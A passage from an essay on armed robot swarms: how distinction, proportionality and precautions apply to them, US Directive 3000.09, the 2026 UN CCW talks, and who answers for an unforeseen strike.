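**Distinction** means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Software that can recognise a rifle may not recognise that the person holding it is trying to surrender.

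**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A robot can estimate how many people are near a launcher, but the launcher's military value depends on the commander's plan. In a swarm, one robot's strike can also change whether another's is proportionate. If three drones attack the same launcher and the first destroys it, the other two may injure civilians for no military advantage.

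The rule on precautions in attack requires people to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be protected. "Feasible" is hard to apply to a force with very few people. A commander might truthfully say that checking 300 targets an hour was impossible, but the army created that problem when it chose the ratio of robots to people. An assessment of what was feasible should include the decision to send so many armed robots with so few people to approve their attacks.

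### American policy

The Pentagon's main written policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

The directive defines autonomous weapons much as the Red Cross does, and calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A salvo of drones against a radar site that a commander chose could therefore count as semi-autonomous, while drones searching a valley for anything that looked like a launcher would be autonomous.

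Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment. The exemptions include some human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

The directive requires realistic testing and requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask for further instructions. These requirements fit swarms well, but "appropriate levels" is vague enough to allow 12 seconds per target or five minutes. The directive is also a policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

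### The UN talks after November 2026

The UN's expert group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript of a later meeting. States met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). Countries at the UN meeting agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether they would be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. Because the convention works by consensus, any country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at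 UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Some observers and former officers now say states should be ready to consider a separate process that does not require consensus.

The expert group's December 2025 draft rules cover weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target parameters in advance. A swarm would therefore fall under the proposed rules if a person approved a whole class of targets, but might not if a person approved each target.

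The draft's limit on the number of attacks would need to specify whether it applies to each robot or to the whole swarm. If each robot may attack twice, a swarm of 100 may attack 200 times. But the draft defines a weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components, so a whole swarm could count as one system with one limit.

In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported a later draft as a basis for negotiations but named two serious omissions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC had sought in 2021. The other was a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This rule would exclude targets such as a civilian bus, which can lawfully be attacked while it carries soldiers but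 may be civilian again by the time a robot attacks it.

Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would matter a great deal when one person commands many robots, because these are often the objects that one person can most safely approve as a class. The limit would exclude many of the lorries and buildings that armies also want to attack.

### Who answers for an unforeseen strike

Suppose a commander permits a swarm to attack only launchers. Three robots see a water tanker from different angles, and each classifies it as a launcher with low confidence. They share their assessments, treat one another's reports as independent confirmation and attack. Nobody wanted or expected the swarm to do this, even though every robot worked as designed.

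Sparrow, who later argued with Henschke that machines would direct people in much of warfare, set out the best-known argument about such cases in *Killer Robots* (2007). It goes roughly like this:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. Designers who warned that a weapon might choose the wrong target can't fairly answer for each of its choices.
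3. The more a weapon decides for itself, the less a commander's order determines what it attacks, so the commander can't fairly answer either.
4. The machine can't answer, because punishing it would be meaningless.
5. Nobody can therefore answer for such deaths, and armies should not use the weapons.

The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for deciding to deploy the swarm. A commander who sends it over a town, knowing that it sometimes makes unexplained mistakes, has chosen to put the people there at risk. The commander is responsible for that risk even without foreseeing the exact mistake.

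This reply is stronger when there are many strikes. If a force makes 20,000 strikes a year and tests suggest that one in 1,000 will hit the wrong target, it should expect about 20 wrong strikes. Nobody knows which ones they will be, but officials who read the test results know roughly how many to expect. They can reject that number as too high, and if they accept it, they are answerable for that decision.

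The reply is weaker when the commander took every reasonable precaution. If the swarm had passed realistic tests, the order was narrow and the area seemed empty, it may be unfair to blame anyone for the attack on the water tanker. Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that the same is true when a well-made shell goes off course. Sparrow's supporters can answer that a gunner at least chose the target, while here nobody did. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that difference matters, and better software won't resolve the disagreement.

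Criminal law can leave no one to convict when a robot kills unlawfully. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness, so a commander who was only careless may not be guilty of one. Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish, but a robot can't commit a crime. The commander might still face military discipline, and the state can owe compensation.

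Under the UN draft, people and states can't transfer responsibility to machines, and states must ensure that individuals are accountable. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, adds in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control. That seems right for individual blame, though a state can pay compensation even when no individual had much control.

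A practical approach is to ask which decision led to the strike and who could have made it differently:

| What went wrong | Who should answer first | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The order allowed attacks in a crowded area | The commander who gave it | The order and what the commander knew |
| The software failed in conditions it was supposed to handle | The officials who approved it, and its developer | Test results and software version |
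| The commander used the swarm in untested conditions | The commander | Test limits and mission conditions |
| Two units gave conflicting orders | The units' common superior | Orders and handover messages |
| The approver had too little time | Whoever set the number of robots per approver | Time spent on each proposal |

Without such records, blame is likely to fall on the approver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. An approver with 12 seconds per target fits that description closely. They approved the strike, but the officer who assigned them 100 armed robots had far more power to prevent the mistake.
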